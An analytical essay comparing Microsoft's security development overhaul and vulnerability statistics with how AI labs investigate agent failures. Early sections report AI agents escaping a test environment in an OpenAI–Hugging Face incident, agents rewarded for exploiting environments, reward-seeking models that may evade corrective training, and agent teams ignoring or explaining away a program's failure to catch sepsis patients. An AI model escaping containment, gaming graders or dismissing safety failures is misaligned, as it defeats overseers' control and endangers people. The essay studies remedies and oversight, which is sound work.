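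In its technical report, OpenAI promises tighter confinement and network controls, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, and changes to how it trains and audits its models. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The plan's many engineering measures give this complaint some support, although the plan also includes changes to training.

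Changing the model is less certain to work. When a model has learned to do the wrong thing, developers usually add training examples in which doing it gets a low score. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will do well on the new examples too, so the training has nothing to penalize. It may teach the model only that graders care about one more thing. Their experiments did not test this argument, but they cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

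Another advantage of software repairs is that they carry over to later versions. Microsoft's fix to idq.dll went into the source code, so programmers who built the next version started with the corrected file. A lab that trains a new model keeps its data, methods and tests, but it has to check again whether the old behavior has gone. A growing collection of tests based on past failures may therefore be the closest thing a lab has to a lasting patch.

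Filters are easier to keep in place when the model changes because they sit outside it. In the terms of Microsoft's engineers, a filter is an exploit mitigation because it leaves the model's underlying tendency unchanged. METR thinks OpenAI's cyber filters would probably have blocked many steps in the attack if they had been on, although it did not test this. A filter that is itself a model will sometimes make mistakes, and it protects only the places where someone has switched it on.

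### Public records of agent failures

Software companies and researchers give each publicly known vulnerability a number in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Vendors, customers and security companies use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. A typical record lists the product and the affected versions, so customers can check whether they have the fix. Microsoft's security bulletins of the 2000s worked in much the same way, and without them no one could count the company's vulnerabilities.

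The Hugging Face incident involved both a software flaw and an agent failure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, notes that the software company JFrog worked with OpenAI on the previously unknown weakness that let the agents out of their test environment. Such a weakness fits the existing system for handling software flaws because it belongs to a named product whose maker can issue an update. The agents' readiness to look for such weaknesses doesn't fit so easily. It has no single location, it may appear in several models to different degrees, and no version number marks when it disappears.

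Agent failures can still be recorded, but the record would look more like an aircraft accident report than an entry in a catalog of software flaws. It would have to state which model was running, what tools and permissions it had, which safeguards were on, what its task was, and in what share of runs the failure occurred. It should also report that share after the repair.

METR has asked labs to do something similar, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants them to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would ask what motive lay behind the behavior and how training and deployment had produced it. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so investigators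 would have many cases to study.

OpenAI's conduct after the incident shows how far a lab will go voluntarily. It published a 37-page technical report and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, much more information than a security bulletin used to contain. But OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and it agreed with METR to limit the work to seven questions. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong objected to these restrictions, and one called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The seven questions did not include how the behavior arose in training, which matters most for preventing a recurrence.

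### What defenders of the process reply

Supporters of Microsoft's approach think this argument makes ordinary software sound easier to fix than it is. In programs that do several things at once, some bugs appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and they may disappear whenever a developer tries to observe them. Repairs did not always last either. Microsoft's specialists searched for similar flaws around each reported one, and the SDL included a servicing phase because its designers expected vulnerabilities to keep turning up.

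This reply is a good answer to the claim that software failures are always easy to reproduce, but a weaker one to the claim that they can be located in the code. Even the most erratic bug has a cause in the code, and a developer who finds it can explain why the failure won't happen again. A lab that has retrained a model can usually report only that the failure has become rarer in its tests.

The defenders' better reply is that a post-mortem can address any kind of cause. In its post-mortems, Microsoft asked which test could have found a flaw and whether the company needed to change its training, tools or process. The same questions can be answered in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks, let supposedly separate agents share a service, kept an evaluation running after an alert, and sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Someone at OpenAI was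 responsible for each of these, and three of the four can be corrected without knowing how the model works internally. One reader on LessWrong proposed starting by retiring ExploitGym.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that researchers diagnosed and found a remedy for, although no line of code was faulty. The researchers asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. For the patients in the test, catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the budget.

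The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In each comparison, all the agents ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and the difference was small with two less capable models.

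The main reason was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, and when they found that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Each agent followed its instructions by staying within its own part of the work. Sociologists have described similar behavior in human organizations, including NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

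Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. The only reliable remedy was to have both a safety lead and a manager that wrote down what the whole system had to achieve before dividing the work.

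All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents cooperated throughout, so the remedy might not hold for agents that conceal their actions or pursue their own aims. The team also only had to match the behavior of a single agent, which does not guarantee safety. The size of the gap was also unpredictable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another, so a reviewer who had tested it alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have known how large a gap to expect.

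Even so, the researchers made the teams safer without retraining a model or correcting any code. Like Microsoft's security advisor, the safety lead was a single named party that looked at the whole product and could insist on changes, and the document served partly as a threat model. The failed remedies are just as relevant to a company that wants to copy the SDL. Reviews of each part by agents without authority over the whole did little good, but they are the easiest piece of the process to automate.

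## Whether vulnerabilities fell, and whether the overhaul was the cause

Microsoft published far fewer security bulletins for the first Windows system it built after the memo than for its predecessor. The overhaul probably caused a good part of the drop, but nobody knows how much. The number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are, and nobody measured how hard people were looking at Windows.

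### The first counts

Microsoft's best-known figures are for two server systems, with 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61 percent (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*). The article doesn't say what period these counts cover, but it was reporting on a paper by Lipner and Howard, who counted the critical and important bulletins issued in the year after each system's release.

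Comparing the two products' first years is sensible because it compares them at the same age. The severity ratings are less reliable because Microsoft had no formal rating system when it released Windows 2000 and rated that product's bulletins later.

Lipner and Howard also counted bulletins for two other products, SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000, whose teams had each held a security push before releasing a service pack. The counts covered 24 months on either side of the SQL Server release and 18 months on either side of the Exchange release, and Lipner and Howard reported significant improvements in both products. This design is weaker because each product was older in the second period, so people may have already found the easy flaws or moved on to something newer.

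IIS, the web server that Code Red had attacked, did best. In 2001 Microsoft released patches for it almost weekly. In the two years after releasing IIS 6 with Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued one bulletin for that version, about a component that customers did not get by default.

Naraine also gives company-wide totals, which fell from 72 bulletins in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. These are the least informative of the figures, because one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities and, from 2003 on, Patch Tuesday made it easier to combine fixes.

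Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims because the samples were small and the periods short. Later in the same paper they concluded that the SDL was effective, but their earlier caution fits the data better.

Lipner and Howard also write that when outsiders reported a flaw in an existing product, Microsoft checked whether it would affect versions still in development. For Windows XP Service Pack 2, changes that Microsoft had planned but not yet disclosed eliminated a significant number of the reported flaws. This check is useful because it is based on flaws that people had definitely found. But it leaves out any flaws that the new code introduced, and they give no numbers.

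### Vista's first year

Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, compared Vista's first year with that of Windows XP. People disclosed 66 vulnerabilities in Vista between November 2006 and November 2007, and Microsoft had fixed 36 of them by the end of that period.

Sources differ on the XP total. Computerworld gives 129. Wilson, one of Jones's colleagues, gives 68 fixed and 54 unfixed, or 122, in the post *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*. IT Business gives 65 fixed and 54 unfixed, or 119. A copy of Jones's table in Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability Report Published for Year 1* also has 65 fixed, so 119 is the best-supported total. The choice makes little difference, since Vista's count was 45 percent lower than the smallest total and 49 percent lower than the largest.

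Jones also included three competing systems. For the two Linux systems, Red Hat and Ubuntu, he left out components that had no counterpart in Windows.

| First year after release | Vista | Windows XP | Mac OS X 10.4 | Ubuntu 6.06 | Red Hat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 36 | 65 | 116 | 224 | 360 |
| Security updates | 17 | 30 | 17 | 80 | 125 |
| Days on which updates came out | 9 | 26 | 17 | 65 | 64 |

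The comparison with Linux is the weakest part of the study. IT Business points out that Linux systems consist mainly of outside components whose flaws all become public, while many Windows flaws may never be made public. Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle told Computerworld that there were too many variables to compare Vista with Linux, although he considered the improvement over XP a good sign.

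The fall from 26 update days to nine is mostly due to scheduling, because Patch Tuesday did not exist in XP's first year. But combining fixes does not explain the fall in vulnerabilities, because each update fixed a similar number on average, about 2.1 for Vista and 2.2 for XP.

Dave Marcus of the antivirus company McAfee raised a more serious problem when he told SC Magazine that businesses had adopted Vista much more slowly than XP, and that he knew of no company or federal agency running it. Attackers had little reason to study a system that hardly anyone used. But Eric Schultze of Shavlik, which sold patching software, told the magazine that more than half of Microsoft's patches in August, October and December 2007 applied to Vista. That suggests Vista still shared a good deal of code with older products, so people who studied those products would have found some of Vista's flaws too.

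Vista's record also got worse during the year. *Vista Has Fewest Vulnerabilities at 6-Month Mark* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2007) reported 12 vulnerabilities after six months, five of which Microsoft had rated critical. If both that figure and the full-year 36 count fixed flaws, Microsoft fixed twice as many in the second half as in the first. More people were using Vista by then, and fixes take time to appear after a flaw is reported.

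XP may have been an unusually bad baseline. Microsoft released it on 25 October 2001, so its first year included both the aftermath of Code Red and Nimda and the Windows security push, when people inside and outside the company were searching Windows closely for flaws. But by the time Vista came out, people were finding more flaws in software generally. Microsoft counted more than 3,400 new vulnerabilities across all vendors in the first half of 2007, while the share in operating systems was declining. Microsoft suggested that researchers might have turned to applications because operating systems had become harder to attack. They might also have done so for other reasons, which would have lowered Vista's count without making it safer.

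Jones said his figures did not show which system was more secure. Gartner's John Pescatore thought Vista was definitely a major improvement over XP, but he wanted to measure what attackers were targeting and how much trouble patches caused.

Wilson reported that Microsoft found 60 percent fewer malware infections on Vista than on XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2007. Customers care more about infections than about vulnerabilities, so infections are a better measure. The figure still doesn't isolate the effect of Microsoft's engineering, because malware writers had more to gain from attacking XP, and Vista's early users may have been more careful.

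### Why counts mislead

Suppose a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and researchers find 5 percent of them in a year, so its maker receives 50 reports. The maker then improves its process, and the next version contains only 500. Meanwhile researchers double their effort and find 10 percent of the vulnerabilities. The maker receives 50 reports again, although the program has half as many flaws. (The exact number would be nearer 49, because some of the extra effort goes into finding the same flaws twice.)

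Reports can also fall while the number of vulnerabilities stays the same. If the new version still had 1,000 vulnerabilities but researchers lost interest and searched half as hard, the maker would receive about 25 reports and could announce that it had halved the number of vulnerabilities.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of Microsoft's figures. If security had not improved, the drop from 62 bulletins to 24 would mean that people searched Windows Server 2003 about 61 percent less than they had searched Windows 2000. That seems unlikely so soon after the worms. Vista's drop would require about 45 percent less searching, which is more plausible because few businesses were running Vista.

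A product's vulnerability count can rise because people search harder for flaws, as happened with Office. Microsoft patched five flaws that affected all versions of Office in 2005, and 24 in the first eight months of 2006, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Office Under Siege*. The count rose partly because outside researchers were paying more attention to applications. It also rose because Microsoft, as the SDL required, was fuzzing the coming Office 2007 and patching current versions against the flaws it found.

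Counts also give every flaw the same weight. Krebs on Security (2010) compared ranking programs by their number of flaws to judging Swiss cheese by the number of holes. The security company Bit9 had just ranked Google's Chrome browser first on a list of vulnerable applications, with 76 serious flaws in ten months. Marc Maiffret of eEye, the firm that had reported the idq.dll flaw, said very few exploits existed for Chrome, whereas attackers had many for Adobe's products.

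Krebs preferred to measure how long customers were exposed, which bulletin counts do not measure. By this standard, Microsoft was doing badly in 2006, four years after the memo. Working attack code for known, unpatched critical flaws in older versions of Internet Explorer was publicly available on 284 days that year, compared with nine days for Firefox. Krebs had also found, from three years of critical Windows updates, that Microsoft was taking longer to fix flaws as time went on, although it had persuaded more researchers to report them privately.

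The kinds of flaws people find may be more informative than the number. On 29 March 2011, Microsoft (2011) released a progress report on the SDL covering 2004 to 2010. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft used its own and outside information to conclude that secure development can catch vulnerabilities earlier and reduce the cost of fixing them late. A critic on a secure-coding mailing list replied that neither the number nor the types of Microsoft's vulnerabilities had changed much over the years.

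Christey (2011), in *Microsoft SDL report card*, disagreed. Steven Christey, who worked at MITRE, which runs the CVE catalog, thought the high numbers were unsurprising because so many people targeted Microsoft's products. He also thought Microsoft's vague bulletins hid a change in the kinds of flaws. Readers took a phrase such as "memory corruption" to mean the same old problem, but many of the flaws were now ones that few people could detect or reliably exploit, such as a program using memory it had already released. If researchers have to look for obscure flaws, the obvious ones have probably become scarce. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits what outsiders found when they tested Office.

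### The same test on old and new versions

The best way to separate the number of flaws from the effort spent looking for them is to test every version equally hard. Three outside researchers, Dan Kaminsky, Adam Cecchetti and Mike Eddington, did this by fuzzing several versions of Office. Dark Reading's *Financial Services Industry Employs Microsoft SDL In New Secure Software Model* reports that they found 126 exploitable or probably exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven in Office 2010, a fall of 94 percent.

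Will Dormann of CERT, working independently of Kaminsky, also found a dramatic fall. According to Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared*, Office had come to do better than OpenOffice, a free rival. Linux Today cautions that because the tests were automated, they are a poor measure of the real threat to users.

These tests also favored Microsoft because they looked for the type of flaw it had worked hardest to remove. By the time Microsoft's *Improvements in Office Security* appeared, the company had put Office 2010, then unreleased, through four times as many fuzzing runs as Office 2007 had received. Flaws of other types may have been just as common as before. But the focus on fuzzing also makes the cause easier to identify, because the SDL required fuzzing, the Office team did a great deal of it, and the flaws that fuzzing can find became rare.

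A second test produced a very different result. Windows notifies programs of events such as mouse clicks and key presses by sending them *window messages*. In 2000 Justin Forrester and Barton Miller sent malformed messages to 33 programs on Windows NT and an early copy of Windows 2000, and all of them crashed or froze. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing In The Year 2000* (2019) repeated the test on 28 programs for Windows 10, with the same fuzzer and up to 500,000 messages at a time. Twenty-six of them (93 percent) failed, including Word, Excel and Notepad. Only Windows Calculator and Avast's antivirus program passed.

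These failures reflect poor workmanship but are rarely a security problem. An attacker can't send window messages over a network, and since Vista, Windows has largely stopped low-privilege programs from using them to take over higher-privilege ones. The test also records only whether a program fails, so a program with one flaw gets the same result as one with a hundred.

The two tests together are better evidence that the overhaul caused the improvement than either is alone. If Microsoft's software had improved only because its programmers or their tools were generally getting better, Word and Excel should have become more robust against both kinds of malformed input. Instead, they got much better at handling files, which strangers can send to anyone, but still crashed on messages that strangers can't send. This is what one would expect if engineers followed Microsoft's rule of starting with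 the most exposed code. The tests used different methods and versions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### OpenBSD, Firefox and open-source packages

Other software can show how vulnerability reports change over time without Microsoft's process. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. The study traced each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced it.

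Eighty-seven of the flaws, or 62 percent, were already in the first version the researchers studied, mainly because at least 61 percent of the final version's lines had not changed since then.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that reports slowed from about one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by then. But half of the old flaws eventually reported took more than two and a half years to come to light.

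The study affects how to read Microsoft's figures in two ways. First, if flaws take years to surface, a first-year count misses most of a product's flaws. The figures for Windows Server 2003 and Vista might have looked better or worse after five years. Second, old code can yield fewer reports because many of its flaws have already been fixed, so some of the improvement in SQL Server and Exchange might be due to the code's age.

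But Eric Rescorla had earlier studied four operating systems and found no convincing fall in vulnerability reports as three of them aged, including Windows NT 4.0. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly to check that result, because Rescorla's database did not reliably record when each flaw first appeared. They couldn't measure search effort either, so their counts may have fallen partly because people had stopped looking.

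Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox, covering 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become more secure but that today's developers did not necessarily write safer code. Developers of both programs kept making similar mistakes, especially in managing memory.

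These findings suggest that the programs improved largely because people kept removing old flaws. Much of Microsoft's process, including yearly training and the list of banned functions, was meant to stop developers from adding new ones. The OpenBSD and Firefox studies give some reason to doubt that preventing new flaws is easy, although neither tested training or rules like Microsoft's.

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) looked at 2,422 smaller projects called packages, which are ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. An automated tool had scored each package's security practices out of 10, for instance by checking whether someone reviewed each change to the code. The researchers expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but each additional point was associated with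 about half a vulnerability more. This does not necessarily mean that good practices do harm.

Popularity is the most likely reason. The packages averaged 72 million downloads in a year, and a widely used package attracts both careful maintainers and people looking for flaws. The researchers did not control for popularity. They also studied only packages with at least one known vulnerability, which excluded any packages that good practices had kept free of known vulnerabilities. A package's score explained only 4 percent of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models that used the individual practices explained at most 12 percent.

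Publishing a security policy was one of the practices that mattered most in these models. A policy that tells people where to report flaws may well produce more reports. Microsoft's efforts to get researchers to report flaws privately could have had the same effect. If so, its vulnerability counts understate how much its software improved. The study is therefore a strong reason not to judge any process by the number of reported vulnerabilities, but it is not evidence against the SDL.

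### Counts in 2026

Software security has improved across the industry since the 2000s. Aspen Digital, part of a US policy institute, reviewed the evidence in 2026. It relied heavily on the testing company Veracode, whose data cover more than 1.3 million applications. More than half of the applications Veracode scans now have no major flaw, compared with less than a quarter in 2010. The average vulnerability also became nearly a third less likely to be used in a real attack over less than five years. At Cobalt, a company that attacks its customers' systems to test them, serious problems fell from 20 percent of findings in 2017 to 11 percent in 2024.

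Other trends are worse. About 80 percent of applications still have at least one flaw, and the share with known flaws left unfixed for more than a year rose from 42 to 49 percent. Veracode's customers pay to have their software tested, so that software is probably better than average.

Attackers now use about 85 previously unknown vulnerabilities a year, up from about 30 before 2020. Aspen Digital takes this as a sign of progress because it thinks attackers are having to give up older, cheaper methods. The increase could also mean that there are more attackers, or that defenders have got better at noticing them.

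AI is now changing how many vulnerabilities people find. In 2026 Microsoft introduced MDASH, which uses more than 100 specialized AI agents to look for vulnerabilities, debate whether they are real, and confirm them. It found four critical flaws in Windows, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says that several of MDASH's developers came from a team that won a US government competition with a system that finds and repairs flaws by itself.

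Outsiders have similar tools. Forescout, a security company, describes reports from early 2026 that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI were finding many new vulnerabilities. HackerOne, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, paused some of these payments because AI had led to so many more discoveries. Microsoft's Windows team has automated part of its work to handle more potential vulnerabilities, according to *Microsoft evolving Windows 11 vulnerability management*.

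Microsoft's yearly total for 2026 therefore can't be compared with its 72 bulletins from 2002 to judge the overhaul. Microsoft sells many more products and cloud services than it did then, and a count of individual vulnerabilities will be higher than a count of bulletins. If AI makes searches for flaws ten times as effective, a company would have to remove about 90 percent of its flaws to keep its count level. A sharp rise in reports could even be good news if the company finds the flaws before attackers do and its customers install the fixes.

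AI also writes a growing share of new software, and some of it contains vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital cites a Veracode test in which 100 language models introduced a vulnerability in 45 percent of coding tasks on average. The figure was 30 percent for the reasoning models of late 2025.

### How strong the causal claim is

It is fairly certain that some of Microsoft's most exposed software became harder to attack during the 2000s. The tests of Office are the best evidence, because outsiders ran them and applied the same effort to each version. The drop in bulletins for Windows Server 2003 also supports this, and researchers losing interest would not easily explain a drop that large.

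It is less certain that the overhaul was responsible. We can't observe how Microsoft would have fared against the same attackers had it kept its old practices. Other software companies are an imperfect comparison because many of them copied Microsoft. By the time of Dark Reading's report, people had downloaded Microsoft's SDL tools and guidance more than 850,000 times, and an association of large American financial companies had built its own framework on the SDL. If the whole industry improved partly because of Microsoft's process, subtracting the industry's trend from Microsoft's would understate the process's effect.

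The timing only partly supports the claim that the overhaul reduced vulnerabilities. The first large drop came in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft released more than a year before it launched the SDL. It had gone through the security push but only part of what became the SDL. Its record is good evidence that a company can improve a nearly finished product by stopping other work to look for flaws, but it can't show that the full SDL did better than the push. Vista's record is more relevant to the SDL, but slow adoption makes it the hardest to interpret.

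The most convincing evidence linking a measure to a result comes from Office, where a specific requirement matches the kind of flaw that disappeared. Microsoft introduced most of the other measures several at a time and published only their combined outcome. Its security team thought threat modeling was the most valuable part of the SDL, but Lipner and Howard acknowledge that bug counts tend to understate its role because they don't include the flaws it prevents.

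AI could now provide some of the missing evidence. Microsoft could run a system like MDASH on the source code of Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, with the same computing budget for each, and count the serious flaws it confirms in both. Unequal search effort would then no longer skew the comparison, although a tool may still be better at finding some kinds of flaws than others. Developers of AI agents can keep search effort equal from the start by attacking each new version as hard as the last and recording how many attacks succeed.

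## Which measures did most, and which flaws survived

A lab that borrowed from Microsoft's overhaul would probably adopt only parts of it, so it would want to know which parts were worth the effort. Microsoft introduced most of them together, so the evidence is limited to the opinions of the people who ran the program and what later happened to particular kinds of flaws. The two partly conflict, because the security staff ranked threat modeling first, while some of the clearest gains came from changes to Windows, compilers and programming languages, which protect a program even when its developers are careless.

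### The security team's ranking

Lipner and Howard report that the team agreed threat modeling mattered most, because it guides design, code review and testing. They add that it would do little alone, since a team that listed threats but never tested its countermeasures would be no safer. They call penetration testing "not the way to achieve security," because static analysis, code review and fuzzing remove flaws more thoroughly.

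Lipner and Howard describe these views as anecdotal, unlike their bulletin counts. The people who held them had also designed the process. By 2005 Microsoft had not yet removed any part of the SDL, so nobody had seen how it worked with a part missing. Microsoft has since removed some parts. In 2023 it retired six requirements, added six and made major changes to 19 others, according to Microsoft (2024).

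There is still a good argument for the ranking. Howard wrote in 2007 that many vulnerabilities are design issues, which a team will miss if it looks only for coding mistakes. Idq.dll had both kinds of flaw. A code scanner might have caught the missing length check but would not have flagged the full system rights. A lab could reasonably start with threat modeling for the same reason, but it would be relying on expert advice rather than a measured effect.

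### How exploit mitigations work

The overflow in idq.dll let an attacker change the address of the processor's next instruction. The processor then ran the code the attacker had put at that address.

*Data Execution Prevention* (DEP), the Windows feature that makes memory holding data non-executable, blocks the last step, and the program normally crashes instead.

To get around DEP by reusing the program's own code, attackers had to know where each useful fragment was. This used to be easy because Windows loaded a given component at the same address on every machine. *Address Space Layout Randomization* (ASLR) loads it at an unpredictable address instead. Before Windows 8, an attacker had a 1 in 256 chance of guessing a component's position. Microsoft's *Software defense* (2013) explains that Windows 8 cut this to 1 in 524,288 for many components of 64-bit programs. A wrong guess usually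 crashes the program.

Attackers can get around DEP or ASLR when either is used alone. They can bypass DEP by reusing code at known addresses, and ASLR by filling so much of memory with hostile code that a rough guess at its location is good enough.

Even together, these measures leave gaps. For compatibility, Windows randomized a component's address only if its developers had marked it as compatible, and a single component at a fixed address might supply all the code an attacker needed. Windows 8 added an option to randomize the address of everything a program loaded. Microsoft turned this on for Internet Explorer 10 and Office 2013 but left it off by default because it could break other software. An attacker can also use another vulnerability to read the program's memory and find where its components are. Microsoft expected attackers to rely on this more and more, but considered it progress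 because they would need an additional vulnerability.

In an introduction to both defenses, Schwartz points out that they barely slow programs down and can protect even badly flawed ones without access to their source code. A company can therefore protect thousands of programs without retraining the people who wrote them.

### What happened to attacks

Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, presented the company's figures at a conference in Israel in February 2019. Microsoft was fixing more vulnerabilities every year, but attackers had exploited steadily fewer of them since 2010, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Worms like Nimda no longer appeared regularly.

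Miller also said that exploits for newly patched flaws had become uncommon within 30 days of the patch. Most of the remaining exploitation was aimed at chosen targets. In 2018, 90 percent of the zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before a patch exists) affecting Microsoft's products turned up in targeted attacks. MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, a copy of a ZDNet report, attributes those attacks to state-backed spies. The other 10 percent involved people experimenting with demonstration code.

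These figures cover only detected attacks, and spies try hard to avoid detection. The 30-day window also leaves out a lot. It would have missed Code Red's major outbreak, which came 31 days after Microsoft's patch. Miller acknowledged that mass attacks still happened, usually long after a fix was available.

Miller credited the decline to DEP and ASLR, along with sandboxes, the firewall that Windows XP Service Pack 2 turned on, and a restricted mode for opening Office files. Faster patching could also have caused some of the decline, because an exploit for a patched flaw works on fewer machines once most have the patch.

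Later figures isolate the effect of mitigations somewhat better. Miller found that only 38 percent of the zero-days attackers used against Windows between 2015 and 2019 worked on the newest version, according to TechRadar's *Zero-day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest version*. Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version* adds that mitigations were responsible in about 66 percent of cases. That must mean 66 percent of the failures, since 38 percent of the zero-days succeeded, which would mean mitigations stopped about 41 percent of all the zero-days. The comparison somewhat overstates the newest version's security, because attackers write exploits for the versions their targets run and may not have tried to make them work on newer ones.

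Customers who kept an old version got none of this protection. When Windows XP was ten years old, a Microsoft employee described spending an hour of the morning on a call from a friend whose XP machine had picked up malware despite having the service packs and current antivirus software. It was the fourth such call in a few months.

Some attackers moved to other targets. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR*, written in the Windows 7 era, reported exploits that defeated both defenses in browsers and in other companies' applications. Microsoft knew of no remote exploit that had defeated both in the services built into Windows. This is consistent with attackers moving to where defenses were weaker, often in software that Microsoft's process did not cover, but it is not a count of attacks by vendor. Miller also reported a shift toward phishing and other ways of tricking people,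 which need no software vulnerability.

Opinions of the overhaul depend partly on which of these results a person cares about. *Musings* (2020), an editorial in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, concluded that the 2002 push "didn't work" because administrators still had to install patches constantly, although the worms had slowed down. That verdict is fair if the aim was software with few flaws, but too harsh if it was to stop one attacker from taking over hundreds of thousands of machines in a day.

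### The flaws that survived

Idq.dll's overflow was a *memory-safety flaw*, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such flaws are common in C and C++, in which Microsoft wrote most of Windows. In 2019, 15 years after the SDL became mandatory, they still made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixed each year. The proportion had hardly changed in over a decade despite "intense code review, training, static analysis, and more," according to Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019).

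The SDL may have reduced memory-safety flaws even though their share held steady. If the process had removed half of them and half of all other flaws, the share would have stayed the same. Miller (2020) breaks memory-safety flaws down by kind, which is more informative. The *stack* holds a program's short-lived data, and the *heap* holds longer-lived data. In a *use after free*, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, when something else may already be stored there.

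| Vulnerabilities fixed, by kind | 2006 | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack corruption | 31 | 3 | 11 |
| Heap corruption | 37 | 27 | 130 |
| Use after free | 10 | 184 | 98 |
| Other memory-safety flaws | 11 | 49 | 215 |
| Everything else | 39 | 50 | 216 |
| Total | 128 | 313 | 670 |

The totals depend on how hard people searched and how much software Microsoft sold, so the mix of flaws is more informative. Stack corruption, which attackers favored in the early 2000s and which was the main target of the /GS compiler option, fell from 24 percent of the total to under 2 percent. Other memory-safety flaws took its place. Microsoft's engineers had become good at preventing or finding one kind of mistake, but the language still allowed many others.

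Most of the later mistakes are much harder to see than the one in idq.dll, where a check was missing. In one flaw in the Edge browser, the code correctly checked that a position lay inside a piece of text, but then called another function that could change the text's length before copying data using the old position. The fix moved the check closer to the copying. Microsoft warns that a later programmer could bring the flaw back just by tidying up the code.

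A second Edge flaw was a use after free. The browser saved the location of a block of memory and then converted a value into a number. The conversion could run JavaScript supplied by the web page, which could make the browser free the block. The browser then kept using the old location. To catch this, a reviewer reading a few lines would have to know everything the conversion might trigger elsewhere in a very large program.

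Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. Miller, who was presumably among the people best trained to avoid memory-safety flaws, introduced one into the core of Windows in 2016. An outside researcher found it, and Miller's slides include it as an example.

The size of the code also made review difficult. The Secure Windows Initiative started with two or three people assigned to check all of Windows, a plan that Lipner later called "completely naive" in Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft then spread the work across thousands of developers, but it now says in *Security Development Lifecycle (SDL)* that Windows is too large and updated too often for manual review to keep up.

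By 2019 some of Microsoft's own security staff had lost patience with adding more tools and training. *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), by Gavin Thomas of the Microsoft Security Response Center, lists what developers were expected to master, including analysis tools that took a month or two to learn and an SDL "to wade through." Thomas argued that developers should be free to concentrate on features, and that the programming language should prevent them from writing memory-safety flaws.

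### Changing the language

Languages such as C# had offered memory safety for years. While a C# program runs, it checks the limits of each block of memory, and a *garbage collector* frees a block only when nothing is using it. This adds too much overhead for much of an operating system. Rust, a newer language, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler rejects a program if it can't establish that the program uses memory safely, and the finished program runs about as fast as one in C++.

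Google has the best evidence of what such a change achieves. Around 2019, its Android developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024). The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 for all of 2024, so the lower share was not just the result of finding more flaws of other kinds. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share was below 20 percent by November 2025.

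Google also made its C and C++ code safer during these years, so Rust and the other safe languages don't explain the whole decline in the share of its vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs. But Microsoft had been improving its C and C++ code since 2002, and its share barely changed.

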